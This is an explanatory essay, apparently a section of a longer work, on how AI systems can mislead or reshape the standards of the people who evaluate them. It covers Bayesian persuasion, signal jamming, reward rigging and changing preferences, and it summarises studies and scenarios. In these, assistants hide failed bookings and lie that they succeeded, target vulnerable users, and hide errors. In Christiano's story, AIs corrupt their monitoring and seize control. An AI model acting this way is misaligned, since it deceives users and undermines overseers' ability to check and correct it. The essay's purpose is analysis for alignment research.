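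But Demski doesn't think a rational person should trust whatever they come to believe next. They can trust the results of their own careful reasoning and still refuse a pill that would rearrange their beliefs. Two rational people may trust each other's reasoning, or not trust each other at all. So whether an evaluator's later score deserves more weight depends on the process that produced it. Demski admits that people can't say exactly which processes they would count as continuing their own thinking and which as interrupting it.

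### Does a changed evaluator have more authority?

The same question is harder to answer for values, because no outcome will eventually prove either side right. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he does ask her to revoke it. The older man has more experience, but the younger one foresaw the request and rejected it in advance. Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably regard her promise to the younger man as still binding.

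L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers choices that change both what a person knows and what they want, such as having a child or, in a fictional case, becoming a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, and they know what it is like, but becoming vampires also changed their preferences. Their approval therefore reflects both what they learned and how their preferences changed, and someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't easily separate the two.

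An evaluator who has lived with an AI system's advice for five years is in a similar position. Their experience is a reason to listen to them about what the advice did, but a weaker reason to adopt their new standard, since people can come to value different things through age, habit or persuasion, including persuasion by the AI. Demski suggests that a person's values depend on their trust in the reasoning that refines them. On this view, a developer could ask whether the original evaluator would accept the change as an improvement if told how it came about. The grader who became stricter after seeing an invented quotation would probably have accepted the change. The one who grew tired of long answers probably wouldn't have, so the developer would do better to keep that grader's morning scores.

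## Can an AI choose which evidence its evaluator later sees?

An AI can often influence what its evaluator will see later, even if the evaluator's standard never changes. If the evaluator knows how the AI produced the evidence, the scores are still right on average, but the AI can make them less informative and get more bad work past a pass mark. If the evaluator doesn't know, bad work can keep a high score until the evaluator learns the truth.

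### Repainting the pump

Suppose the six-month inspector judges a pump largely by its appearance. The AI repaints every pump, so the inspector now rates them all "good", although only 60% of the repairs are sound. An evaluator who knows about the paint learns nothing from the reports and keeps every score at 0.6, while one who doesn't know gives every pump 0.818.

The misled evaluator applies Bayes' rule correctly but uses the inspector's old pass rates of 90% and 30%, even though the paint has raised both to 100%. The martingale property therefore protects only an evaluator who models how the evidence was produced.

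The misled evaluator gives higher scores for painting than for good workmanship. If the AI left the pumps unpainted and made every repair sound, the scores would average only 0.754, because the inspector fails a tenth of sound pumps. A test for drift would detect the jump in the average from 0.6 to 0.818 at six months, but it couldn't show whether paint or better repairs caused it.

The evaluator may also know that the AI paints pumps without knowing which ones. Suppose the AI paints half of them, whatever their condition, and the evaluator knows only that proportion. Then 95% of sound pumps and 65% of unsound ones get a "good" report. A calibrated evaluator lowers the score for "good" to 0.687 and leaves the score for "bad" at 0.176. The average score is still 0.6, but the gap between the expected scores of sound and unsound repairs shrinks from 0.385 to 0.153.

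A painted pump also scores 0.687 every time, while an unpainted one averages 0.513. If developers reward the AI for each pump separately, training favours painting even though the evaluator is calibrated. Eventually the AI paints every pump, which makes the reports useless.

Comparing whole policies avoids this. A calibrated evaluator gives the same average score, 0.6, to painting everything and to painting nothing, so painting scores lower once the evaluator subtracts the cost of the paint. *When Your AIs Deceive You* discusses the general case, in which the evaluator knows the AI's exact policy and how the world works, and reasons perfectly. The policy's apparent value then equals its true value, even if the evaluator observes nothing, because they can work out the policy's expected value directly. The paper calls this case unrealistic, and in training the evaluator would have to learn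 the new policy after every update.

### Getting past a pass mark

An AI can also steer an evaluator who knows exactly how it produced the evidence, if the evaluator converts scores into passes and fails. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge will convict if that chance rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result honestly.

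An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

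The same method works for pump repairs. Suppose a repair is approved if its score is at least 0.7, and the AI can choose the inspection. It picks one that every sound pump passes, along with about 64% of unsound ones. If 600 of 1,000 pumps are sound, all 600 pass, and so do 257 of the 400 unsound ones. Each pump that passes scores 600/857, just over 0.7, so its repair is approved. The other 143 pumps fail and score 0.

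The last column of the table shows how much each inspection helps the evaluator if passing a sound pump gains 3 and passing an unsound one loses 7. With these values, 0.7 is the sensible pass mark.

| Inspection | Pumps passed per 1,000 | Unsound pumps passed | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveals the truth | 600 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Original inspector | 660 | 120 | 780 |
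| Designed by the AI | 857 | 257 | 0 |

The AI's inspection passes 86% of repairs, compared with 66% for the original, but is worth no more to the evaluator than no inspection. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical of the best design for the persuader. The evidence leaves the decision-maker either certain or effectively indifferent between two choices.

At most 86% of these pumps can pass a calibrated evaluator, whatever evidence it sees. Every pump that passes scores at least 0.7 and the overall average must be 0.6, so the share that passes can't exceed 0.6/0.7. The martingale property gives no other protection here, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can produce any spread of beliefs whose average equals the starting belief.

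The AI's gain from choosing the evidence therefore depends on how its reward varies with the score. If the reward is the score itself, the average is 0.6 whatever the evidence, so the AI gains nothing. A pass mark creates a jump in the reward that the AI can exploit. With a cap, the AI can gain by withholding evidence. If every score above 0.7 earned a reward of 0.7, the AI would average 0.522 with the original inspection and 0.6 with no inspection, so it would do best by keeping the evaluator ignorant.

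These results assume that the AI and the evaluator start with the same beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) studies persuaders who start with different beliefs from the people they are trying to persuade. Suppose the evaluator thinks 60% of the AI's repairs are sound. If the AI thinks 80% are sound, it expects a fully revealing inspection to raise the average score from 0.6 to 0.8. If it thinks only 40% are sound, it expects the inspection to lower the average to 0.4, so it would rather have no inspection. When their starting beliefs differ, rewarding the score itself no longer removes the AI's incentive to choose the evidence, unless the evaluator also treats the AI's choice of inspection as evidence.

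Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader can't hide or distort a result once it exists. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In one of its examples, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever a political leader wants, and a firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which it has read. If the AI in the pump case could replace a report with a pass more than 64% of the time, a calibrated evaluator would trust passes too little for any pump to reach 0.7. An AI that wants to persuade a careful evaluator therefore needs the inspection to be fairly trustworthy.

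A less careful evaluator is easier to influence. Kamenica (2019) notes that the theory concerns people who understand how their information was generated and respond rationally. The 86% limit therefore doesn't apply to the evaluator who hasn't heard about the paint, and that evaluator passes every pump.

### Choosing when to be scored

An AI might leave the inspections alone but choose the date of its evaluation. For instance, it could ask for a score as soon as a good report came in. A result called the optional stopping theorem limits what this can achieve. If the scores are a martingale on a scale with fixed ends, and the AI chooses the date T using only evidence the evaluator also has, then

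E[ M_T ] = M_0.

The average is still 0.6, however cleverly the AI picks the moment, because stopping after a rise means carrying on after a fall.

With a pass mark, choosing the date does help the AI. Suppose the AI can keep ordering independent inspections from the original inspector until a pump's score reaches 0.7, and the evaluator sees every report. All the sound pumps and about a third of the unsound ones eventually pass, so the overall pass rate rises from 66% to about 73%, still below the 86% limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite a paper by Brocas and Carrillo (2007) on how much someone can gain by controlling a flow of public information in this way.

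Hiding the bad reports is much more effective. If the AI can order up to three inspections and show only the best, 99.9% of sound pumps and 66% of unsound ones will have a "good" report to show. An evaluator who knows this gives a pump with a "good" report 0.695, just below the pass mark, while one who thinks there was only one inspection gives it 0.818.

The theorem also fails if the AI uses private information to choose when each repair is scored. Suppose its gripper sensor shows which repairs are sound. It requests same-day scores for the unsound repairs, which get 0.6, and waits five years for scores on the sound ones, which get 1. The average score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to treat a request for an early score as a sign that the repair is unsound.

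### Effort that fools nobody

An AI may keep trying to impress an evaluator who sees through the attempt. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, explains why with a model of a manager whose talent nobody knows for certain, including the manager. The manager's output in period t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t,

where η is talent, a_t is effort and ε_t is luck. Employers pay the manager in advance, according to what they expect the manager to produce. They can't see effort, but they can work out how much effort the manager has an incentive to make, so they subtract that amount before judging talent. On average they judge correctly. The manager makes the effort anyway, because employers will subtract it whether or not the manager makes it.

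Suppose employers are as uncertain about talent as about luck, so they give the first result half the weight in their new estimate of talent. Effort of a costs the manager the equivalent of a²/2 in wages, and the manager values the one later wage as much as a wage today. An extra unit of effort raises that later wage by 0.5, so the manager adds effort until another unit would cost 0.5, which happens at a = 0.5. Employers expect this effort and subtract 0.5 from the result when they estimate talent. If the manager made no effort, the employers' estimate would be 0.25 lower.

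The effort of Holmström's manager produces something, but effort spent on paint improves the inspection and not the pump, so all of it is wasted, a loss of 0.5²/2, or 0.125. Holmström makes a similar point about students who work hard for grades in a model where schooling has no productive value. Economists call this behaviour signal jamming.

The incentive weakens as employers learn. With these figures, the tenth result would get a weight of only 1/11, and in the long run the manager would have no reason to make an effort. But if talent keeps changing, employers have to keep learning and the incentive persists. This is probably the better comparison for AI, since developers keep retraining their systems. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and finds that the results remain qualitatively the same.

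An AI doesn't have to understand any of this to behave like Holmström's manager, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evidence can mislead even if nobody has altered it, because an evaluator usually sees only part of what an AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* divides the evaluator's mistakes into two kinds. Let J be the true average value of a policy and J_obs the average value it appears to have. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates results, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them, counting overestimates as zero. Then

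J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the evaluator's scores pushes the AI toward the policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose the resulting policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator. The trained policy then has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation, where the AI looks better by increasing the evaluator's overestimates, and the second overjustification, where the AI gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. The paper proves that at least one must occur when the same events always produce the same observations.

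Its examples involve an AI that installs software for someone who sees only a log of the work. In one, the AI can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the AI may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. A user who thinks the second possibility is unlikely will prefer that log to one that shows an error, so the AI learns to hide errors.

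In the other example, a successful installation produces no message unless the AI requests a long report, which the user would rather not read. A suspicious user takes silence to mean that the AI skipped the job, so the AI learns to produce the long report every time. This problem comes from too much suspicion, whereas the first came from too much trust, so telling evaluators to be more sceptical could reduce deception but lead to more unwanted reports. The paper compares this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

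Developers can try to correct for what the evaluator couldn't see. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though the paper attributes one of these successes to luck. In the fourth test, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI had been set to hide errors, so the user's feedback couldn't show that the two cases differed in value.

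A further difficulty, which the paper's model leaves out, is that the AI itself may report the results. The paper gives the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are gaining value.

### Recorded cases

Experiments and developers' reports have described behaviour like this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions a 2017 case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. It also cites OpenAI's 2024 system card (testing report) for its o1 model, which found that o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information.

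Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a version of Llama-3-8B that had already had safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error.

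Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to avoid mentioning the failed booking. Sometimes it said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if it hadn't tried to book anything.

A traveller who gets to the airport without a ticket will discover the lie and lower the rating. But one who stays at home may never find out that the booking failed, and may even be grateful for the advice about the weather. Later ratings therefore penalise the lie but may not penalise the suggestion to stay at home, so training on them could favour the suggestion.

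The assistant also learned to single out users who would reward harmful encouragement. In Williams and colleagues' therapy-like task, it learned to recognise these users from details in their background, even when they made up only 2% of the total. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so an evaluator who knew only its average behaviour would have had little reason to worry.

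Common safeguards gave limited protection. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the assistant's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. When Williams and colleagues asked the trained models to reason in a private scratchpad, the reasoning often justified whatever training had rewarded, so it could mislead developers who read it to find out how a model produced its evidence.

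The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is with real users. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. In one task, users who took a harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The model is also far weaker than current systems. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because imperfect feedback causes it.

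### A world that looks good in hindsight

Later evidence exposes many deceptions, so developers might wait longer and punish any they discover. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) considers where this could lead. AI systems in the story run factories, investments and defence, and their work becomes too complicated to judge directly, so people judge it by results, such as whether the money in their accounts grows and whether cities stay safe in war games.

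Early failures are easy to correct. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report a profit it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. The developers respond by penalising fraud that is discovered later, correcting the figures used in training, and adding more cameras and auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look bad a year later, and people become richer, healthier and happier by every measure they have.

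But AI systems also build and maintain the cameras, and people gradually lose the ability to check them. Christiano's systems avoid any disaster that someone would eventually report, but have no reason to avoid one that would never appear in the reports. In the end, machines seize the data centres and sensors, stop anyone who tries to intervene, and fill the records with good news. By the standard used in training, nothing has gone wrong, even though people are dead or powerless.

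Penalties discourage concealment that the evaluator is likely to discover, but they may not be enough, because they also reward the AI for making discovery less likely. Suppose hiding a fault raises a pump's score by 0.218 if the fault stays hidden, and the evaluator eventually discovers 5% of hidden faults. Hiding faults then raises the average score unless the penalty is more than 0.95 × 0.218/0.05, or about 4.1, when a sound pump is worth only 1. If the AI halves the chance of discovery, the necessary penalty rises to about 8.5.

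Cotra's *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover makes a similar argument about a hypothetical AI called Alex, which might be able to edit the records of its actions before anyone reviews them. Doing so would immediately raise its reward and reinforce whatever led it to try, and a later penalty might not fully reverse this. Cotra also considers better-informed evaluators, but satisfying even the best ones Alex's developers could find might not require complete honesty. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, honesty would not have been the best strategy on every question, even with the finest scholars of the age as evaluators.

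In Christiano's story, AI alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story also assumes that the systems keep pursuing what their training rewarded, which he considers one of its least realistic features. Systems with some other goal might behave well only until they had enough power to pursue it, in which case he would expect failure to come earlier.

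In the comments, some readers objected that war, propaganda or plain incompetence would cause a crisis long before the ending. Christiano partly agrees, and says in the story that society might fall into disorder much sooner. Others asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to solve the problem. He replies that they do, but that it may not be enough. He expects real people to have more time and make more progress than those in the story.

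It is harder to explain why no AI inspector exposes the plot, since developers could offer a large reward for doing so. Christiano accepts that this would work if people could understand the inspector's explanation. The story is possible only if the plan doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone points out all its hidden dangers. The plan might, for example, rely on new AI systems that people can assess only through other systems' predictions. In the story, inspectors trained to be sceptical always report a danger they can't demonstrate, while other inspectors report that all is well, and people can't tell which to believe.

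## Can an AI change the standard by which it will be judged?

An AI can change the standard if the standard depends on anything the AI does. Requiring the expected standard to be a martingale doesn't prevent the AI from influencing it, because the AI can leave the average unchanged and still match the standard to whatever outcome is easiest to reach. Developers can make the standard independent of the AI's actions, but people then lose most of their freedom to revise it as they learn.

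Changing an evaluator's standard is different from misleading the evaluator about the outcome. An AI that repairs a pump badly could hide this from the owner by painting over the repair. If it instead persuades the owner that a pump's appearance matters more than its reliability, the owner can know exactly what happened and still give the repair a high score.

### Learning a standard by asking

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their standard while already earning reward from it. In its main example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to aim for. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child adopts it. Success comes more easily to bankers, so the child earns a reward of 10 under the banker standard and only 1 under the doctor standard.

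Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say:

- Suppose the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable, because facts outside the child's control fix the standard.
- Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the standard by choosing the parent. This process is riggable, because the child's policy shifts the expected standard.
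- Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable. If the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent still decides the career, and no fact about the world makes one answer the right one.

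To state this precisely, let e(h) be the expected standard after a history h of actions and observations. It gives each outcome the average of the scores that the possible standards would give it, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, for every history h and every action a,

Σ_o P(o | h, a) · e(h, a, o) = e(h),

where o is what the AI observes next. This is the martingale property, with the added requirement that it must hold whatever the AI does. Every uninfluenceable process meets this requirement. The AI is then estimating something fixed, so the tower property applies to its estimates.

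### Why a martingale is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an AI can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and it normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The coin is fair, so the chance that the standard will reward a white victory is one half with or without the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI's best strategy is to swap the rewards and lose.

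Some algebra shows what the martingale property misses. Let S be 1 if the standard rewards a white victory and 0 if it rewards a black one. Let W be 1 if white wins and 0 if black wins, ignoring draws. The AI earns 1 when S and W match. Since S averages one half,

expected reward = 1/2 + 2 · Cov(S, W),

where the covariance, Cov(S, W) = E[SW] − E[S]E[W], measures how far the standard and the result go together. The martingale property fixes the average of S but leaves the covariance free. An AI that tries to win against an equal opponent has a covariance of 0 and earns 0.5 on average. An AI that swaps the rewards and loses every game has a covariance of 1/4 and earns 1.

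An honest AI also raises the covariance. If it became good enough to win 90% of its games, it would earn 0.9 by making the result fit the standard. The swap instead changes the standard to fit a result that the AI can easily reach. The expected standard is one half in both cases, so checking it for drift can't distinguish good play from manipulation.

Averages can hide a similar problem among pump owners. Suppose half of all owners would come to care mainly about noise and half about electricity bills. An AI could encourage the owners of quiet pumps to care about noise and the owners of efficient pumps to care about bills. The process is riggable because the AI shifts each owner's standard, but a survey would still find an even split, and almost every owner would be pleased with their pump.

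Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any unriggable process, it is possible to construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected standard after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes then reward exactly the same behaviour.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the constructed standard may be one that nobody would choose. In one such construction, the parents answer independently, and if both would say "banker", the child's standard is 1.5 times the banker standard minus 0.5 times the doctor standard, so success as a doctor counts against the child. If the parents would disagree, the standard is an equal mixture of the two. After the child has asked one parent, these standards average out to the right answer, but neither parent holds them.

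### Giving up reward to get an easier standard

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might be judged by. Suppose again that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now lowers the child's score by 1 under either standard. The child still asks her, because it then falls under the easier banker standard and scores 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would lead to the doctor standard and a score of 1. But asking the mother scores lower than asking the father under both standards, with 9 instead of 10 under the banker standard and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor standard.

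Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an AI maximising its expected reward under an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that, for any riggable process, one can change what each standard rewards, without changing the process itself, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents in a small grid. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker standard gives 10 for the money, the doctor standard gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. An ordinary agent uses an equal mixture of the two standards until it hears its first answer, which it then adopts. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one,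 whose standard is whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it counts | Reward by the correct standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor"; the agent knows | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor"; the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
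| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother would say, but her answer doesn't count until it has asked her, so it wastes four moves asking. In the second case, it knows that asking either parent would leave it with the doctor standard, so it avoids asking. It counts half of the 10 for the money, minus 0.1 for the move, but the money is worth nothing by the correct standard.

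In the third case, the process is unriggable, but the agent still goes wrong because it asks the father, who is nearer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then loses 0.3 for its moves and earns nothing by her standard. Its true average is therefore 0.5 × 5.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. In the last case, the process is uninfluenceable. The parents always agree, so the father's answer is as good as the mother's, and the ordinary agent earns as much as the counterfactual one.

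### A standard from a world without the AI

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a standard written on paper in an envelope. If developers tell an AI to follow the standard that was in the envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change it. If they tell it to follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the AI can write its own. They could instead tell it to follow the standard that would have been in the envelope in an hour if they had never switched the AI on. The AI could still write a message, but it would learn nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

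The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Developers choose a default policy, such as staying switched off, and use the standard the process would have produced under that policy. If the AI repairs a pump, they score the actual repair by the standard the owner would have held after five years if the AI had never worked there. That owner is hypothetical, so developers would have to estimate the standard, perhaps from similar owners who hired a human repairer.

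*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to adults at the entrance and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses reward if a random check shows that it gave out a wristband wrongly, but it earns reward for every drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives everybody a wristband. The remedy is to reward each drink according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Checking every card would earn a poor score because it bothers customers, but the robot never has to do it.

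Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that people can't use a standard taken from an imaginary world to control the AI in the real one. If a manager took a wristband away from a drunk adult, the robot would have no reason to stop serving them. Their alternative is to count only the drinks served to customers whose identity cards a human has checked, rewarding the robot for serving adults and penalizing it for serving minors. The robot can't change a customer's age, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

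Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the AI is running. Developers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is a serious drawback for hindsight evaluation. The graders who revised their criteria as they read model outputs were often discovering what they wanted, but the outputs prompted the revisions, so a model that chose its outputs strategically could have steered those revisions. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to revise.

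Having the AI treat people's words as evidence about preferences that existed before it acted can avoid the problem if the AI has a good model of how words relate to preferences. It would then learn nothing from an answer it had talked someone into, so it would have no reason to try. But if the AI assumed that people always say what they mean, and it threatened somebody until they said they were happy, it would conclude that they enjoyed being threatened. Its standard would be uninfluenceable in the formal sense, because preferences are fixed in its model, but the standard would also be wrong.

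### When people's preferences change

The approach also assumes that people have fixed preferences for the AI to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which actions move the world from one state to another and a single reward function scores every step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a "cognitive state" θ for the person the AI serves. This state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

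An action can now change both the world's state s and the person's cognitive state, with probabilities

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

and each θ has its own standard, R_θ. The same person may therefore score the same step differently at different times, and developers have to decide which of those scores to use. Carroll and colleagues point out that simply adding θ to the description of the world doesn't avoid this decision. The most natural way of doing so is to score each step by the person's standard at that moment, which is itself a choice.

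In the paper's central example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories makes him a believer, and he returns to his original state if the AI stops showing them. The original Bob rates being left alone 10 and being shown the theories −100, even for times when he would believe them. As a believer, Bob rates being left alone −100 and being shown the theories 100.

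Carroll and colleagues compare several ways of combining these scores. "Real-time reward" scores each step by Bob's standard when the step begins, and "final reward" scores every step by his standard at the end. The totals are:

| Number of steps | Leaving Bob alone, either method | Theories at every step, real-time reward | Theories at every step, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
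| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the AI gains by turning Bob into a believer once there are three steps, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. Under final reward, it gains immediately. The final score is Bob's evaluation in hindsight. He remembers everything the AI showed him and answers honestly, but he now approves because the AI has changed him.

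If developers had recorded both of Bob's scores for the theories, they would see a predictable jump from −100 to 100. A martingale test would therefore detect that something was wrong, but it couldn't establish which score to use.

### Should the last judgment count most?

The argument for final reward is that people generally refine their wants and judgments over time, so their last view of events should be their best. It works well in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, in which a website can show readers real news or clickbait. Readers enjoy the clickbait for a moment and then lose faith in the site. The standard they hold afterwards favours news, so an AI trained on final reward shows them news.

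The argument against final reward is that it ignores earlier judgments, so the AI can gain by changing the person in any way that raises the last score, even if the person's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who originally gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to interference. Interference makes the person a more generous scorer, who gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to interference. The person prefers being left alone by the same margin before and after the change. But over a single step, final reward gives 20 for interfering and 5 for not interfering. Real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's judgment at the time, has the same flaw over longer periods. Over two steps, interfering once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving the person alone earns 5 + 5 = 10.

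According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback already resembles final reward. Raters read the whole response before scoring it, so its flattery or authoritative tone can influence them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because it treats the effect of each new word on the reader as a change of preferences. But it suggests that waiting five years for a rating would worsen an existing problem rather than create a new one, because the AI would have far more time to influence the rater.

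Carroll and colleagues show that always trusting the original preferences when the AI has caused a change is too simple. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would side with the original Bob and the changed Diana, but because the numbers in the two cases are exactly the same, no rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can do both.

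A critic could reply that the model must have left out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information from people in practice. A critic could also say that Bob's −100 is not negative enough. If he strongly objects to becoming a believer, he could give the theories a score low enough to outweigh any later approval. But Bob the believer could then raise his own score, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

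### How a longer horizon affects influence

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI systems that plan further ahead have more incentive to influence people. The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues find that lengthening it has three effects, so whether the incentive grows depends on the case.

A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. An AI can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if training covers only five steps.

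A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because the benefits have more time to outweigh the initial loss, as in Bob's case under real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for deterministic settings with two possible standards and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

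The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal the harm that influence does. Clickbait that looks good when judged only by the next click looks bad once the reader's later loss of trust is counted too. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

All three effects can occur in one case. In an example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the AI gets a reward of 1 per step for leaving a person alone. If it influences them, it gets -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. With a horizon of one step, the AI can't change the person's standard. With two to five steps it can, but its total reward is lower than if it left the person alone. Influence gives the higher total from six to fifteen steps, but not at sixteen or more. Lengthening the horizon from three steps to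 ten would therefore create an incentive for influence, and lengthening it from ten to twenty would remove that incentive.

A change meant to remove one kind of influence can also lead to another. In a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues, developers lengthen a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the recommender then learns how to make users addicted.

Scoring actions later can lengthen an AI's effective horizon even when it considers only one action at a time. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching during the whole session. If developers repeatedly retrain it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it learns the same policy as a system that plans the entire session. Similarly, rewarding each pump repair according to the owner's opinion five years later gives training an effective horizon of five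 years. The reward then reflects anything the AI did in the meantime to change that opinion.

### Whose standard should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to this question, and find flaws in all of them.

| Objective | Standard used to score each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that step | Changing the person can pay |
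| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The standards the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those standards |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's standard at each step, if the AI leaves the development of their standards unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
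| Myopic reward | The person's current standard, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which standard is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

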